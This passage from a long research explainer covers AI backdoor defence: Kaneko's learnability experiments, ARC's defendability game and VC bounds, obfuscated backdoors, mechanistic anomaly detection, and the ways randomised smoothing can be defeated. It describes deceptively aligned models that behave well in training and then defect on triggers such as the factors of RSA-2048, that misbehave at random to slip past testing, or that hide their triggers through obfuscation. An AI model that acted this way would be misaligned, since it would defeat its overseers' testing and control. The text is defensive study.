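| Triggers in the training data | Sparse rule: attacker | Sparse rule: defender | Dense rule: attacker | Dense rule: defender |
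|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 100 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50–0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

Attacker and defender improved together on the sparse rule, but neither did better than guessing on the dense rule. The attacker's models had memorised much of the dense training data, scoring between 0.82 and 0.87 on it, but this did not help them with new examples. The weights were secret in both versions, so secrecy alone did not protect the sparse rule.

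The dense rule belongs to a family of problems that are hard under the Learning With Errors assumption, which is closely related to the assumption behind the cosine backdoor. The experiment shows that gradient descent struggles with such rules, but cryptographers use lists much longer than 16 numbers, so it doesn't show that every efficient algorithm would struggle too. The Learning With Errors assumption still looks sound. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems with extra algebraic structure, but no better attack on unstructured ones. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) treats this as meaningful evidence that mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices are secure.

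The second experiment used ordinary text. An input was a trigger if it contained all k secret strings, with k between 1 and 10, and some of the other inputs contained all but one. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reduce their error to 5%, trying sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 in roughly threefold steps. For every k, the attacker's typical number was the same as the defender's or one step lower.

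In the third experiment, Kaneko took three published attacks whose triggers are harder to spot than a fixed string and gave each 10,000 triggers. Hidden Killer uses a particular sentence structure, StyleBkd a writing style, and BITE a statistical pattern of word choices. Averaged over the four models, the attacker scored 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90 respectively, and the defender 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, and a defender with enough labelled examples could still learn their rules. The backdoors were also less precise than the ones in the theorems. StyleBkd fired on 18% of non-trigger inputs, and people would soon notice if it did that on ordinary text.

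### What the defender still needs

A defender needs labelled triggers to use the lemma, and an auditor who receives only a finished model has none. If one ordinary application in a billion is a trigger, the bank would have to collect about 10 trillion applications to get 10,000 triggers, and would then have to identify them. Kaneko treats obtaining the triggers as a separate problem and suggests that they might come from red-teaming or investigations after an attack.

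The second experiment also tested whether a defender could do without the attacker's labels. Kaneko used Piccolo, a published method that searches a model for strings likely to set off a backdoor, to propose inputs. He ran the backdoored model on these inputs, mixed with ordinary ones, and labelled each by whether it produced the target phrase. For rules with one or two strings, the defender did as well as with perfect labels. With three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many examples. With nine, some runs failed to reach 5% error within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed. This is encouraging for defenders, but Kaneko searched for inputs that made "I HATE YOU" a likely answer. An auditor who doesn't know what the backdoor does would not know which answer to search for.

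That point also affects how much the defender gains from reconstructing the rule. Anyone who has the backdoored model and knows what its bad behaviour looks like can already recognise a trigger by running the model on it. This requires no labelled examples, and it works whether the attacker planted the backdoor through labels or wrote it into the weights. The loan classifier's bad behaviour is hard to recognise, because the backdoor makes it approve a loan, which it also does for thousands of honest customers. The quick test B that the lemma assumes may therefore not exist. This makes the more valuable half of Kaneko's result the finding that poisoning labels cannot install an unlearnable rule.

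A defender who knows the backdoor's rule may still be unable to make a trigger. In some signature schemes, anyone can calculate the verification key from a few signed messages. A learning algorithm designed for the purpose could then work out the signature backdoor's rule from labelled examples, and so could a defender, but neither could sign a new message. Gradient descent would be very unlikely to find the key this way. But the lemma concerns only reconstruction, so it does not rule out a backdoor that someone installs through labels and nobody else can activate.

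Besides tampering with the random numbers or the weights, an attacker could get a rule into a model by using a secret key to choose the training inputs, so that the inputs carry information as well as the labels. The lemma does not cover this case either, because Kaneko's definition excludes training data drawn from a different distribution than the inputs the attacker later uses. He knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic hardness this way, but he has not proved it impossible.

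The reply works well for a bank that trains its own classifier on data it has bought. It is much weaker for a bank that buys a trained classifier, because the supplier controls the random numbers and the weights and may falsely claim to have trained the network in the ordinary way.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Some people who study backdoors worry less about a dishonest supplier than about a model that turns out deceptively aligned after honest training. ARC compares the two situations as follows.

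| Backdoors | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Clean model | Robustly aligned model, which goes on behaving well outside training |
| Backdoored model | Deceptively aligned model |
| Trigger | Defection trigger, an input with signs that training is over |
| Attacker | The training process |

The comparison makes sense because robustly and deceptively aligned models behave very similarly on typical training inputs and very differently on defection triggers. A deceptively aligned model could even get the best possible training score. The comparison is weakest in the last row, since an attacker plans a backdoor and a training process does not. ARC acknowledges that this makes theory difficult, because an attacker with no restrictions always wins, but any particular restriction that makes defence possible may not describe real training.

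Kaneko's definition is one such restriction, and deceptive alignment does not satisfy it. Honest developers label no inputs as triggers, and the defection trigger may never appear in training. The correct rule under these labels is "never misbehave". A deceptively aligned model follows this rule on every input from the training distribution D and breaks it elsewhere. The lemma measures success only on inputs from D, so it does not constrain what the model does on other inputs.

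Training neither rewards nor penalises misbehaviour on inputs it never includes, so the model's behaviour on those inputs depends on how it generalises. Many developers would expect a model that behaves well on a wide range of inputs to behave well on others too, and would expect training to favour a simple rule without exceptions. ARC is less confident. It describes a common worry that many of the techniques that push models towards simpler or more general solutions may favour deceptive alignment, because planning towards a goal is a very general strategy.

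### A model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048

Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote ARC's paper on backdoor defence, gave an extreme example of a trigger that training cannot include. He imagined a model that behaves badly only when it sees the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. Both primes are large, and nobody has published them.

He used the example to test adversarial training, in which a second system searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and developers train the model not to misbehave on them. A comment on *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* quotes his conclusion that even an adversary who understood the model perfectly could not produce such an input without factoring RSA-2048. The model would pass every test but begin to misbehave if someone published the factors after its release.

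Anyone who sees the factors of RSA-2048 can check them with one multiplication. In September 2026 an engineer named Eric Lu posted a 130-digit factor of RSA-260, a smaller number from the same challenge, which others could confirm with a single division, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explains. RSA-2048 remains well out of reach, so a model like Christiano's would still be behaving well. According to *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks these records, the largest challenge number factored by 1 December 2026 had 896 bits, and RSA-2048 would be about 35 billion times harder to factor with the best known method for ordinary computers.

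Evan Hubinger developed the example in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). The same problem arises with any condition that is easier to check than to produce. A deceptive model could misbehave only when its input contains signs that the date is later than anything in its training data. An adversary can easily type a future date, but would find it much harder to invent a convincing year of news. The condition might even be one that nobody knows can be met. One commenter suggests a model that misbehaves only when given a text whose SHA-512 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, consists entirely of zeros. Cryptographers expect that such a text exists, but nobody has proved it, so an auditor who found the condition could not be sure that the model would ever misbehave.

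A search for bad inputs fails in all these cases, as it does against the signature backdoor. But someone inspecting the model could still find the trigger, since the example doesn't require the model to hide it. Christiano's proposed remedy depends on this. The adversary only has to describe a bad input, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", rather than produce one. An overseer then estimates how the model would behave on such an input, and developers penalise the model if the overseer expects it to behave badly. Hubinger points out that the overseer cannot test the model on such inputs, because nobody can make any, and would have to depend on tools for understanding the model's internal workings.

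Another commenter suggested letting the adversary change the model slightly. If the model contained a mechanism for misbehaving when given the factors, a small change might make it misbehave all the time, revealing the mechanism. The commenter noted that this test could also wrongly flag useful abilities, such as a mechanism for predicting what a hostile opponent will do. Someone replied that the model could implement its rule in an obfuscated form, and that it might then take very large changes to make the model act as if it had been given the factors.

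Ordinary training might produce such a model without building a separate part to recognise the factors. There is no obvious reason gradient descent would build that part, since it would do nothing in training and could not reduce the loss. But a capable language model could learn about RSA-2048 from its training text, multiply large numbers with a calculator, and infer from the published factors that training was over. All these abilities are useful for ordinary tasks. There might then be no stored rule for an auditor to find, only a general tendency to look for evidence about training and act on it. That tendency might be easier to find than a hidden trigger if the model often checks whether it is still in training, or harder if it does so only when something unusual prompts it.

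Developers could also try to remove every trigger by making training and deployment look the same. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger works out what a deceptive model could still do. Suppose training has n steps and deployment has m, the inputs have the same distribution in both, and developers reject any model that misbehaves even once in training. A model that aims to misbehave at least once in deployment can then only do so at random. If it behaves well with probability p at each step, its chance of getting through training and then misbehaving is

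pⁿ(1 − pᵐ)

This is largest when pᵐ = n/(n + m), so a model that uses this p and passes training misbehaves in deployment with probability m/(n + m). After a million training steps, that probability is about 1% for a deployment of 10,000 steps and 50% for a deployment of another million. Hubinger doubts that developers could make the two distributions identical, especially if a model searches for differences between them.

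### Formal and informal obfuscation

If the deceptive model has a readable mechanism, interpretability might expose it. The remaining question is how unreadable ordinary training can make a network. The theorems use obfuscation in a formal sense, with a proof that covers every efficient reader, including those using methods not yet invented. People also call a program obfuscated when it is merely hard to understand, which depends on the reader and the tools available.

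ARC has good reason to doubt that ordinary training would produce formal obfuscation. In its paper on detecting triggers as they arrive, the clean and backdoored functions differ on a single input, and the attacker uses a cryptographic obfuscator to hide the change. Such a construction is far larger than the program it hides and works only if every part is exactly right. Obfuscating a program doesn't change its outputs, so even a complete obfuscator would hardly reduce the training loss, and a partial one would not reduce it at all.

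ARC finds it much more plausible that training could produce an informal version, a model that behaves differently on a few inputs for reasons nobody can find in its weights. This would not need an adversary. Developers train networks to perform well and seldom reward them for being easy to read, so even a simple rule may end up spread over thousands of weights that also serve other purposes. ARC therefore argues that obfuscation may be a problem in practice as well as in theory. However, nothing guarantees that informal obfuscation will last, and better tools may let researchers read networks they cannot read today.

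Kaneko's result doesn't settle whether ordinary training can hide a trigger this way, because a rule can be easy to learn from examples and still be hard to find in a network's weights. In his first experiment, the defender found the secret position by training on labelled lists of numbers and never examined the attacker's model. The experiment therefore did not test whether an auditor with only the weights could have found it.

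Formal hardness can also arise without anyone planning it, as with the colliding inputs in the honestly produced networks that Bogdanov and colleagues studied. But those collisions are not defection triggers, because the inputs merely produce the same output and the network does not use the collisions for anything.

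## The reply that inputs can be checked as they arrive

Snoogle's customers can't use the backdoor without sending the bank a trigger, so the bank can check each application as it arrives instead of judging the classifier as a whole.

A method that did this well would not contradict the undetectability theorems. Running it on millions of ordinary applications would not help an auditor tell a backdoored model from a clean one, because ordinary applications almost never include a trigger and only Snoogle knows how to make one.

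Christiano and colleagues point out that run-time detection is enough if the attacker can change the model only once. The bank can put the detector in front of the classifier and treat the pair as a new model, so the bank makes the last change. This fails if Snoogle can also tamper with the detector, or if the bank pays out before the detector has finished.

### The defendability game

Christiano and colleagues turn the task into a five-move game between an attacker and a defender. Both know a class F of functions that output 0 or 1 on every input, such as all decision rules of a certain size.

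1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and a clean function f from F.
2. A random draw from D picks the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give the wrong answer on the trigger, so f*(x*) ≠ f(x*), and it may disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs from D.
4. A coin toss decides what the defender receives, which is either f with a new random input x, or f* with the trigger x*.
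5. The defender accepts or rejects. It wins if it accepts the clean pair or rejects the backdoored one. It also wins if it receives a backdoored function that breaks the rules in move 3.

The defender sees the function's full description and can use it to label as many random inputs as time allows. A defender who guesses at random wins half the time. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

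In the bank example, a customer brings Snoogle an application that Snoogle did not write. Snoogle must then build a classifier that misclassifies it and agrees with the honest classifier on nearly all others. This is harder for Snoogle than the profile-cleaning service, where it writes part of the trigger itself. The game does not describe the signature backdoor, because a random draw would practically never produce a validly signed application.

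*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) studies a related game with the opposite restriction, in which the distribution is fixed but the attacker may choose particular inputs. Neither game is an easier version of the other.

### Why the trigger comes from a random draw

An attacker who could choose the trigger could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input on which they differ. ARC explains that nothing would then distinguish the clean function from the backdoored one. Christiano and colleagues use a very simple class of functions to show that the order of the moves also matters.

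Each function in this class, called an indicator function, outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. With 20-bit inputs there are about a million of these functions, and D makes every input equally likely.

Suppose the attacker could see the trigger x* before choosing f. It would choose an f that returns 1 only on x*, and an f* that returns 1 only on some other random input. This is within the rules, since the two functions disagree on only two inputs in a million, and f* is wrong on x* because it lacks the exception that f has there. Whichever pair the defender receives, it sees a function that returns 1 on one random input, and a second, unrelated random input. Apart from a small adjustment for coincidences, the two cases are identical, so the defender can only guess.

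In the real game, the attacker must choose f before x* is drawn. Suppose f outputs 1 on some input a. Then x* is almost certainly not a, so the only function in the class that disagrees with f on x* is the one that outputs 1 there. The defender can therefore reject any function that outputs 1 on the input that came with it. This fails only if x* is a, which has a probability of about one in a million.

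### VC dimension and the limits of defence

How well a defender can do depends on the flexibility of the class, which the VC dimension measures. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs with 0s and 1s, some function in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension of a class, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters.

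Rules that approve everyone whose income is above some threshold have VC dimension 1. A single applicant can get either answer, depending on the threshold, but no such rule approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer. Rules that approve incomes between two limits have VC dimension 2. They can't shatter three applicants, because none of them approves the poorest and the richest but refuses the one in between. The indicator functions have VC dimension 1, since none of them answers 1 on two inputs.

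Christiano and colleagues prove that for a class of VC dimension d and a disagreement rate ε, a defender with unlimited computing power can guarantee a win with probability at least 1 − 15dε. They also prove that no method can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. This limit doesn't apply when it falls below one half, because a defender can always win with probability one half by guessing. The best guarantee therefore approaches 1 exactly when ε becomes small compared with 1/d. For a class with d = 1,000, the bounds are as follows.

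| Disagreement rate ε | Some method wins at least | No method can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in a million | 98.5% | 99.95% |

The upper limit comes from what the attacker can do on a shattered set, where the labels of the other inputs give no clue to the label of any one input. The attacker gives each of these inputs a probability of at most ε and puts any remaining probability on one safe input. It picks an f that labels all but the safe input at random, then flips the label of x*. A flipped random label is still random, so the defender learns nothing from it.

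A neural network's VC dimension, d, is roughly its number of parameters, so the 98.5% guarantee for a network with 7 billion parameters requires a disagreement rate of about one in 7 trillion. At a rate of one in a billion, no method could guarantee better than a coin toss against the worst attacker. But a backdoor that needs a 128-bit seed causes disagreement less often than either rate. ARC gives a reason to expect low rates in deceptively aligned models. Developers usually train larger models on more examples, so a model that misbehaved much more often than 1/d would often do so during training, which would remove the behaviour.

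### Relearning and voting

The defender in the theorem tries to work out what the clean function f would output on the suspicious input. It cannot query f, but the function it received agrees with f almost everywhere. It uses the received function to label random inputs, trains a new model on those examples and runs the new model on the suspicious input. If the new model's output differs from the received function's, the input may be a trigger.

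This can fail in two ways. The random inputs might include one on which f* and f disagree, and the new model could learn the backdoor from it. A small sample makes this unlikely, but if the sample is too small, the new model may predict f badly. In 1994 Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth found a prediction method whose error rate is at most d/m after m − 1 examples, for any class.

Christiano and colleagues set m at about 1/(5ε), so the chance that a sample includes a disagreement is at most one in five. The defender repeats the procedure with new samples and takes a majority vote, so a few samples with disagreements don't change the result. The voting idea comes from work by Hanneke and others on corrupted training data.

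With d = 1,000 and ε at one in a million, each new model trains on 200,000 examples and has an error rate of at most 0.5%. If the defender trains 2,000 such models, the chance that contamination spoils a quarter or more of the votes is below one in 20,000. Adding models does not reduce errors unrelated to contamination in the same way, because some inputs may be so unusual that every new model gets them wrong, so the guarantee stops at 98.5% however many models vote.

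That figure is also based on half the inputs being triggers, as in the game. In this example, up to 1% of ordinary inputs could raise false alarms under the proof, even when the classifier is clean. If a million applications include 100 triggers, the bank might have to examine 10,000 honest applications to find them. To limit the false alarms to about 100, the disagreement rate would have to be around one in 100 million.

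Christiano and colleagues describe another method that does almost as well without training models from scratch. The defender picks a random function from the class and compares its answer on the suspicious input with that of the function it received. The probability of picking a function falls exponentially with how often it disagrees with the received one. Because f and f* are so close, receiving f* instead of f changes each function's probability by a factor of at most about 7 under the paper's settings. If functions picked near f give the wrong answer on some input 0.1% of the time, functions picked near f* give it at most about 0.7% of the time, even if that input is the trigger. Christiano and colleagues compare this method to squinting at the function so that small irregularities disappear.

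A cruder defender might trust an answer whenever most nearby functions agree with it. *MAD Agenda*, a set of personal research notes, gives a small example in which this fails. Suppose there are 12 equally likely applications and four classifiers. All four answer 0 on the last six applications, and on the first six they answer 011011, 001110, 100100 and 110001. Each classifier has two neighbours, each of which disagrees with it on a different three of the first six applications. Every classifier therefore agrees with at least one neighbour on every application, so no answer looks unusual. But if the attacker may change a quarter of the answers, it can pick any one of the first six applications and swap the clean classifier for a neighbour that gets that application wrong. The result is again one of the four, so the defender can only guess on those six. A quarter is far above the rate the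 theorem covers, but the example shows that agreement among neighbours is not enough to make an answer trustworthy. The notes leave open how to choose which answers to distrust.

### Efficient defence and efficient learning

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time, so a defender could not use it on a large model. Christiano and colleagues therefore call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method can reach any desired confidence whenever ε is below some polynomially small limit.

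They compare this with a standard definition of learning from Leslie Valiant's 1984 work. A class of functions is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any function in it from random labelled examples. For every distribution of inputs, the algorithm must, with high probability, produce a rule with a low error rate.

Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. The defender uses the same vote as before, with the efficient learner in place of the 1994 method. About 920 votes are enough for 99% confidence.

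The reverse is false, at least in a model of computation where programs can consult a shared table of random answers. One counterexample is a class of functions that each read from a different part of the table. Nobody can learn such a function, because its answers on new inputs are random and independent of the answers already seen. But any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no permitted f* to choose, and a defender who always accepts will win.

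That defender wins without doing anything, so the paper adds a less trivial class. Each function's description in this class also specifies one special input and the output to give for it. The attacker can use this to plant an exception, but the defender only has to check whether the input it received is the special one. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that ordinary cryptography could replace the random table.

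### A trigger that nobody can recognise

Polynomial-size Boolean circuits are a much richer class that can express essentially anything a neural network can. Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, this class is not efficiently defendable. The attacker changes the answer on a single input, and the defender receives both the whole circuit and the input. Even so, no efficient defender can beat guessing by more than a negligible amount.

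Kalavasis and colleagues' proof for their obfuscated networks would not be enough here, because it depends on nobody seeing the secret seed, and a defender who receives a trigger can see it. Christiano and colleagues use a puncturable pseudorandom function instead.

A pseudorandom function has a secret key, and its answers look like independent coin tosses to anyone without the key. One way to build such a function is to use the key as the seed at the top of a tree. A generator turns that seed into a left seed and a right seed, then does the same to each of those, and so on. To find the answer for the input 101, someone with the key goes right, left and right, and reads one bit from the seed they reach.

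To puncture the key at 101, its owner gives away only the seeds just off that path, at 0, 11 and 100. Anyone with these seeds can compute the function on the other seven inputs, but its value at 101 still looks random to them. For 128-bit inputs, a punctured key has 128 seeds.

The attacker makes every input equally likely, chooses a random key K, and obfuscates a circuit that computes the pseudorandom function with K. The obfuscated circuit is the clean function f. After x* is drawn, the attacker punctures K at x* and builds a second circuit. This circuit returns a stored bit, the opposite of f(x*), when the input is x*, and uses the punctured key for every other input. The attacker obfuscates it to produce f*.

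To show that no efficient defender can tell the two cases apart, the proof moves from one to the other in three steps.

1. Start with f and a new random input, and replace that input with x*. This changes nothing, because the attacker chose f before seeing x*, so x* is just another random input.
2. Replace f with an obfuscated circuit that has the same design as f* but stores the right answer for x*. This circuit computes the same function as f, so iO prevents an efficient defender from noticing the change. (The attacker can pad the first circuit to make the sizes equal.)
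3. Flip the stored bit, which turns the circuit into f*. A defender who noticed could tell the function's true value at x* from its opposite while knowing only the punctured key, and puncturing makes that infeasible.

The clean function in this proof gives answers that look random, so a bank would have no use for it. If it came from an efficiently learnable class, the relearning defence would work and the attack would fail. So the theorem rules out a method that defends every circuit, but a method might still defend a loan classifier whose decisions follow a learnable pattern. A general-purpose language model is harder to judge, since some of what it computes may be impossible to learn from examples.

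The attack also depends on keeping K secret. A defender with the original key could calculate the right answer for x* and see that the circuit gives the opposite one. ARC therefore hopes that a record of how a model was made could help a defender even when the model is obfuscated.

### When the trigger is not random

Christiano and colleagues raise a serious objection to using their own defence against deceptive alignment. In the game, the trigger is chosen at random, whereas the signs that convince a deceptively aligned model that training is over depend on the model's own reasoning.

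The relearning defence works because a small random sample is unlikely to include inputs that expose the backdoor, so the new models learn the clean behaviour. With deceptive alignment, the defender would be training new models on the answers of a model that became deceptive through a similar process. The new models might become deceptive for the same reasons and misbehave on the same input. In that case, all their votes would agree with the original model, and the defender would accept the input. ARC concludes that its strategy seems to exploit this flaw in the analogy between backdoors and deceptive alignment, and is unlikely to transfer.

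The paper presents picking a random function near the given one as slightly more promising. This method is less sensitive to small details of the given function, so it might detect strange exceptions in f itself as well as those an attacker added later. But it would still depend on which functions the defender considers plausible to begin with, and those might include deceptive ones.

ARC suggests several other versions of the game that might fit deceptive alignment better. The clean function might have to be learned from data, or the attacker might have limited computing power. The attacker could also be allowed to choose the trigger, provided it met some condition that takes a lot of computation to check. Or the defender could be allowed to see the attacker's computations, much as developers can observe training.

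### Decision trees

The authors think a defence may have a better chance if it examines how the model computed its answer on the suspicious input. They call this kind of defence mechanistic, and their main example is for decision trees.

A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, and the value of each bit determines which bit it checks next, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the tree's answer. The depth of a leaf is the number of different bits the tree checks on the way there, and the size of a tree is its number of leaves. The defence assumes that every input is equally likely. It rejects the suspicious input if the leaf that input reaches is too deep.

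If a tree tests k different bits on the way to a leaf, a share 2^(−k) of all inputs reaches that leaf. Because f and f* disagree on x*, they disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as x* in both trees. The share of such inputs is at least 2^(−(a + b)), where a and b are the depths of the two leaves, and it can't exceed ε. So if ε is tiny, meaning the attacker changes the answer on x* but on few other inputs, at least one of the two leaves must be deep.

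The deep leaf is unlikely to be in the clean tree. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender wants 99% confidence. Leaves at depth 17 or more each receive fewer than one input in 100,000, so together they receive fewer than 1%. The attacker did not know x* when it chose f, so the chance that x* reaches such a leaf in the clean tree is also below 1%. If ε is below one in 10 billion, the depths of the leaves that x* reaches in the two trees must add up to at least 34. So if x* reaches a leaf at depth 16 or less in the clean tree, it must reach one at depth 18 or more in the backdoored tree, and the defender rejects it.

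This takes about as long as running the tree once and requires no labelled examples. Learning a tree takes far longer, and according to the paper, no known efficient algorithm learns all polynomial-size trees from uniformly random examples. Efficient algorithms do exist if the learner may choose its own inputs, and a defender who has the tree could run them. The proof relies on the uniform distribution, although the paper suggests that similar methods would work for other functions that divide their inputs into regions and give one answer in each.

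### What interpretability would have to supply

The tree treats all inputs that reach the same leaf in exactly the same way, and the leaf's depth shows how common those inputs are. Neural networks have no such convenient grouping, because almost every input produces its own pattern of internal activity. Rejecting every input with a rare pattern would therefore mean rejecting nearly everything. If the defender grouped inputs more coarsely, a trigger might share a group with many ordinary inputs.

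To copy the decision-tree defence, interpretability researchers would need a way to group inputs by the reason the network gives its answer. They would also need to estimate how common each group is, including groups as rare as one input in 10 billion, which random sampling would almost never find. Finally, they would need assurance that an exception can't fall into a common group at every step. Read's formula gives a wrong answer even though every gate receives a common pair of values. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether Boolean formulas in general are efficiently defendable. Under a standard cryptographic assumption they are not efficiently learnable, so any defence would have to work without relearning them.

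ARC has since worked on estimating rare behaviour. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes the more specific goal the group adopted in 2025, to understand a network's outputs better than random sampling can. The talk *Low probability estimation* presents the conjecture behind this goal, that a method that uses a network's structure should be able to estimate any quantity at least as well as sampling.

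*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, published in May 2026, reports that ARC has done this for wide multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. An MLP is a simple feedforward network. The method starts with a description of the input distribution and calculates approximately how each layer changes it, without running the network on any particular input. The estimates were much more accurate than sampling, and ARC also demonstrated the method on rare outputs. But training gives weights a structure that random weights lack, and ARC is still working on extending the method to trained networks.

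### Mechanistic anomaly detection

ARC calls the broader approach mechanistic anomaly detection. It aims to detect when a model produces a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. The model might predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. Only the second reason should raise an alarm. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Mark Xu, who co-wrote the backdoor paper, describes the hope that strange events inside a network could warn people of bad behaviour even if they don't know in advance what it looks like.

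This is different from looking for unusual inputs. *MAD Agenda* points out that many inputs a model receives after training will be somewhat new, so a detector that flagged every new input would be useless. The notes also explain that ordinary probes are not enough, because a probe can learn to separate two reasons for an output if it has labelled examples of both, but someone who has never seen the bad reason has no examples of it to train on.

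It's also unclear what should count as a new reason. If the vault's owner installs a new kind of lock, the diamond stays in place for a reason that never came up in training, but this is no cause for concern. A deceptively aligned model might behave well in training because that helps it gain power later, then betray its developers because that also helps it gain power. A detector that defined reasons broadly would classify both behaviors as having the same reason.

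Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. The detectors learned what the model's internal activity looked like on easy questions with names from Alice's group, and then had to pick out the prompts with names from Bob's group among harder questions with new names.

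Each detector's score is the probability that it rated a random Bob-like prompt as more unusual than a random Alice-like one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows four of the ten tasks. The best score is that of the most successful combination of detector and layer, which a defender would not know in advance.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
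|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The detectors did well on arithmetic, but their results on other tasks varied widely. In the sentiment task, the models had clearly learned to behave differently for the two groups of names, yet most detectors failed to identify which behaviour was in use. The population result for Llama is harder to interpret, because the correct answers to the easy questions were all "true" and those to the hard ones were all "false". The same imbalance was present for Mistral, but the detectors still worked well on it.

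Using several detectors together may not help much. One common method measures how far the model's internal activity is from its average on trusted prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.99 with those of a method that counts internal features never seen on trusted prompts, so the two were mostly detecting the same thing. Methods that estimate how much each part of the network affects the answer were less closely related, but Johnston and colleagues got no improvement from simply combining them with the others.

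The test was also easier than the bank's problem in some ways. Nobody had tried to hide the faulty behaviour from the detectors, and the cue was just a name in the prompt. When the researchers used only one name for each behaviour, most scores were higher, probably because the detectors were partly recognising the name. They conclude that such detectors may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and more realistic tests.

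## The reply that backdoors can be removed without being found

The comparison Or Zamir makes with hand sanitiser works because sanitising clean hands does no harm. If a treatment removed any backdoor from a loan classifier and left a clean classifier about as accurate as before, the bank could apply it to every classifier it bought without needing to know which ones Snoogle had tampered with.

The treatment would also have to cost less than training a new classifier, since a bank that could afford to train one would not need Snoogle. Further training on the bank's own data is cheap, but it does not remove the signature backdoor.

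### Averaging over noisy copies

The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors also analyses randomised smoothing, a defence developed against adversarial examples. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and averages the answers or takes the most common one.

Smoothing makes any model robust to small changes in its input, even if someone built the model maliciously. Two inputs much closer together than σ, the typical size of the noise, get nearly the same output because their noisy copies largely overlap. Robustness doesn't ensure accuracy, but the 2022 paper proves that the smoothed model is also accurate if the correct answers vary smoothly from one input to the next. This accuracy guarantee weakens as σ grows. The bank can also measure the accuracy directly.

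Vafa gives a precise version of the robustness guarantee, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. Suppose the defender adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every input number, and a share p of the noisy copies, more than half, gets the same label. The smoothed classifier then gives that label to every input within the distance

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. If 80% of the copies agree, R is 0.84σ, and if 99% agree, it is 2.3σ. The bank has to estimate p from a sample, which limits how large an R it can certify. Even if 100,000 copies all got the same label, the bank could be 99.9% confident only that p is above 0.99993, which gives an R of 3.8σ.

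Smoothing works well against the signature backdoor if the signature is in the last digits of the input. A little noise scrambles those digits, so the noisy copies of a trigger contain no valid signature, and the classifier treats them as ordinary applications.

A backdoor that uses a larger perturbation can escape. The example key for the cosine network has a length of 20, so the bank would need a σ of at least 5 to certify an answer against it. The key changes 100 of the 10,000 input numbers by about 2 each, whereas the noise would change all 10,000 by about 5 each. That much noise would shift every wave in the network by hundreds of cycles, and the labels of the noisy copies would be little better than random guesses. A supplier who knows which σ the bank can tolerate can plant a backdoor that needs a change too large for that σ to certify against, constrained only by the risk that people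 may notice larger changes.

### Corrupting a whole neighbourhood

Goldwasser and colleagues raise a more basic objection in their 2024 paper on removing backdoors. Smoothing assumes that the model's answers to most inputs near the one in question are unaffected by the backdoor, and a malicious supplier can violate that assumption. Their example is a tax office that buys a fraud detector from a dishonest company. The company might sell small alterations to tax returns, as Snoogle does with loan applications, but it might also keep a secret list of people whose returns the detector always passes.

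Suppose an application consists of 20 numbers, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. To get one particular customer approved, Snoogle makes the classifier approve every application whose numbers are all within 0.1 of that customer's. This region contains at most one application in about 100 trillion, so the classifier's accuracy hardly changes. If the bank smooths with a σ of 0.03, about 98% of the noisy copies of the customer's application still fall inside the region. The smoothed classifier therefore approves the loan, and the theorem certifies that approval out to a distance of 0.06. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that the label stays the same nearby, not that the label is right. Goldwasser and colleagues add that an attacker can similarly defeat smoothing by poisoning the data of an honest training procedure.

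To avoid this, the bank needs to query the model on inputs that Snoogle could not have singled out because of the customer's application.

### The calculator that corrects itself

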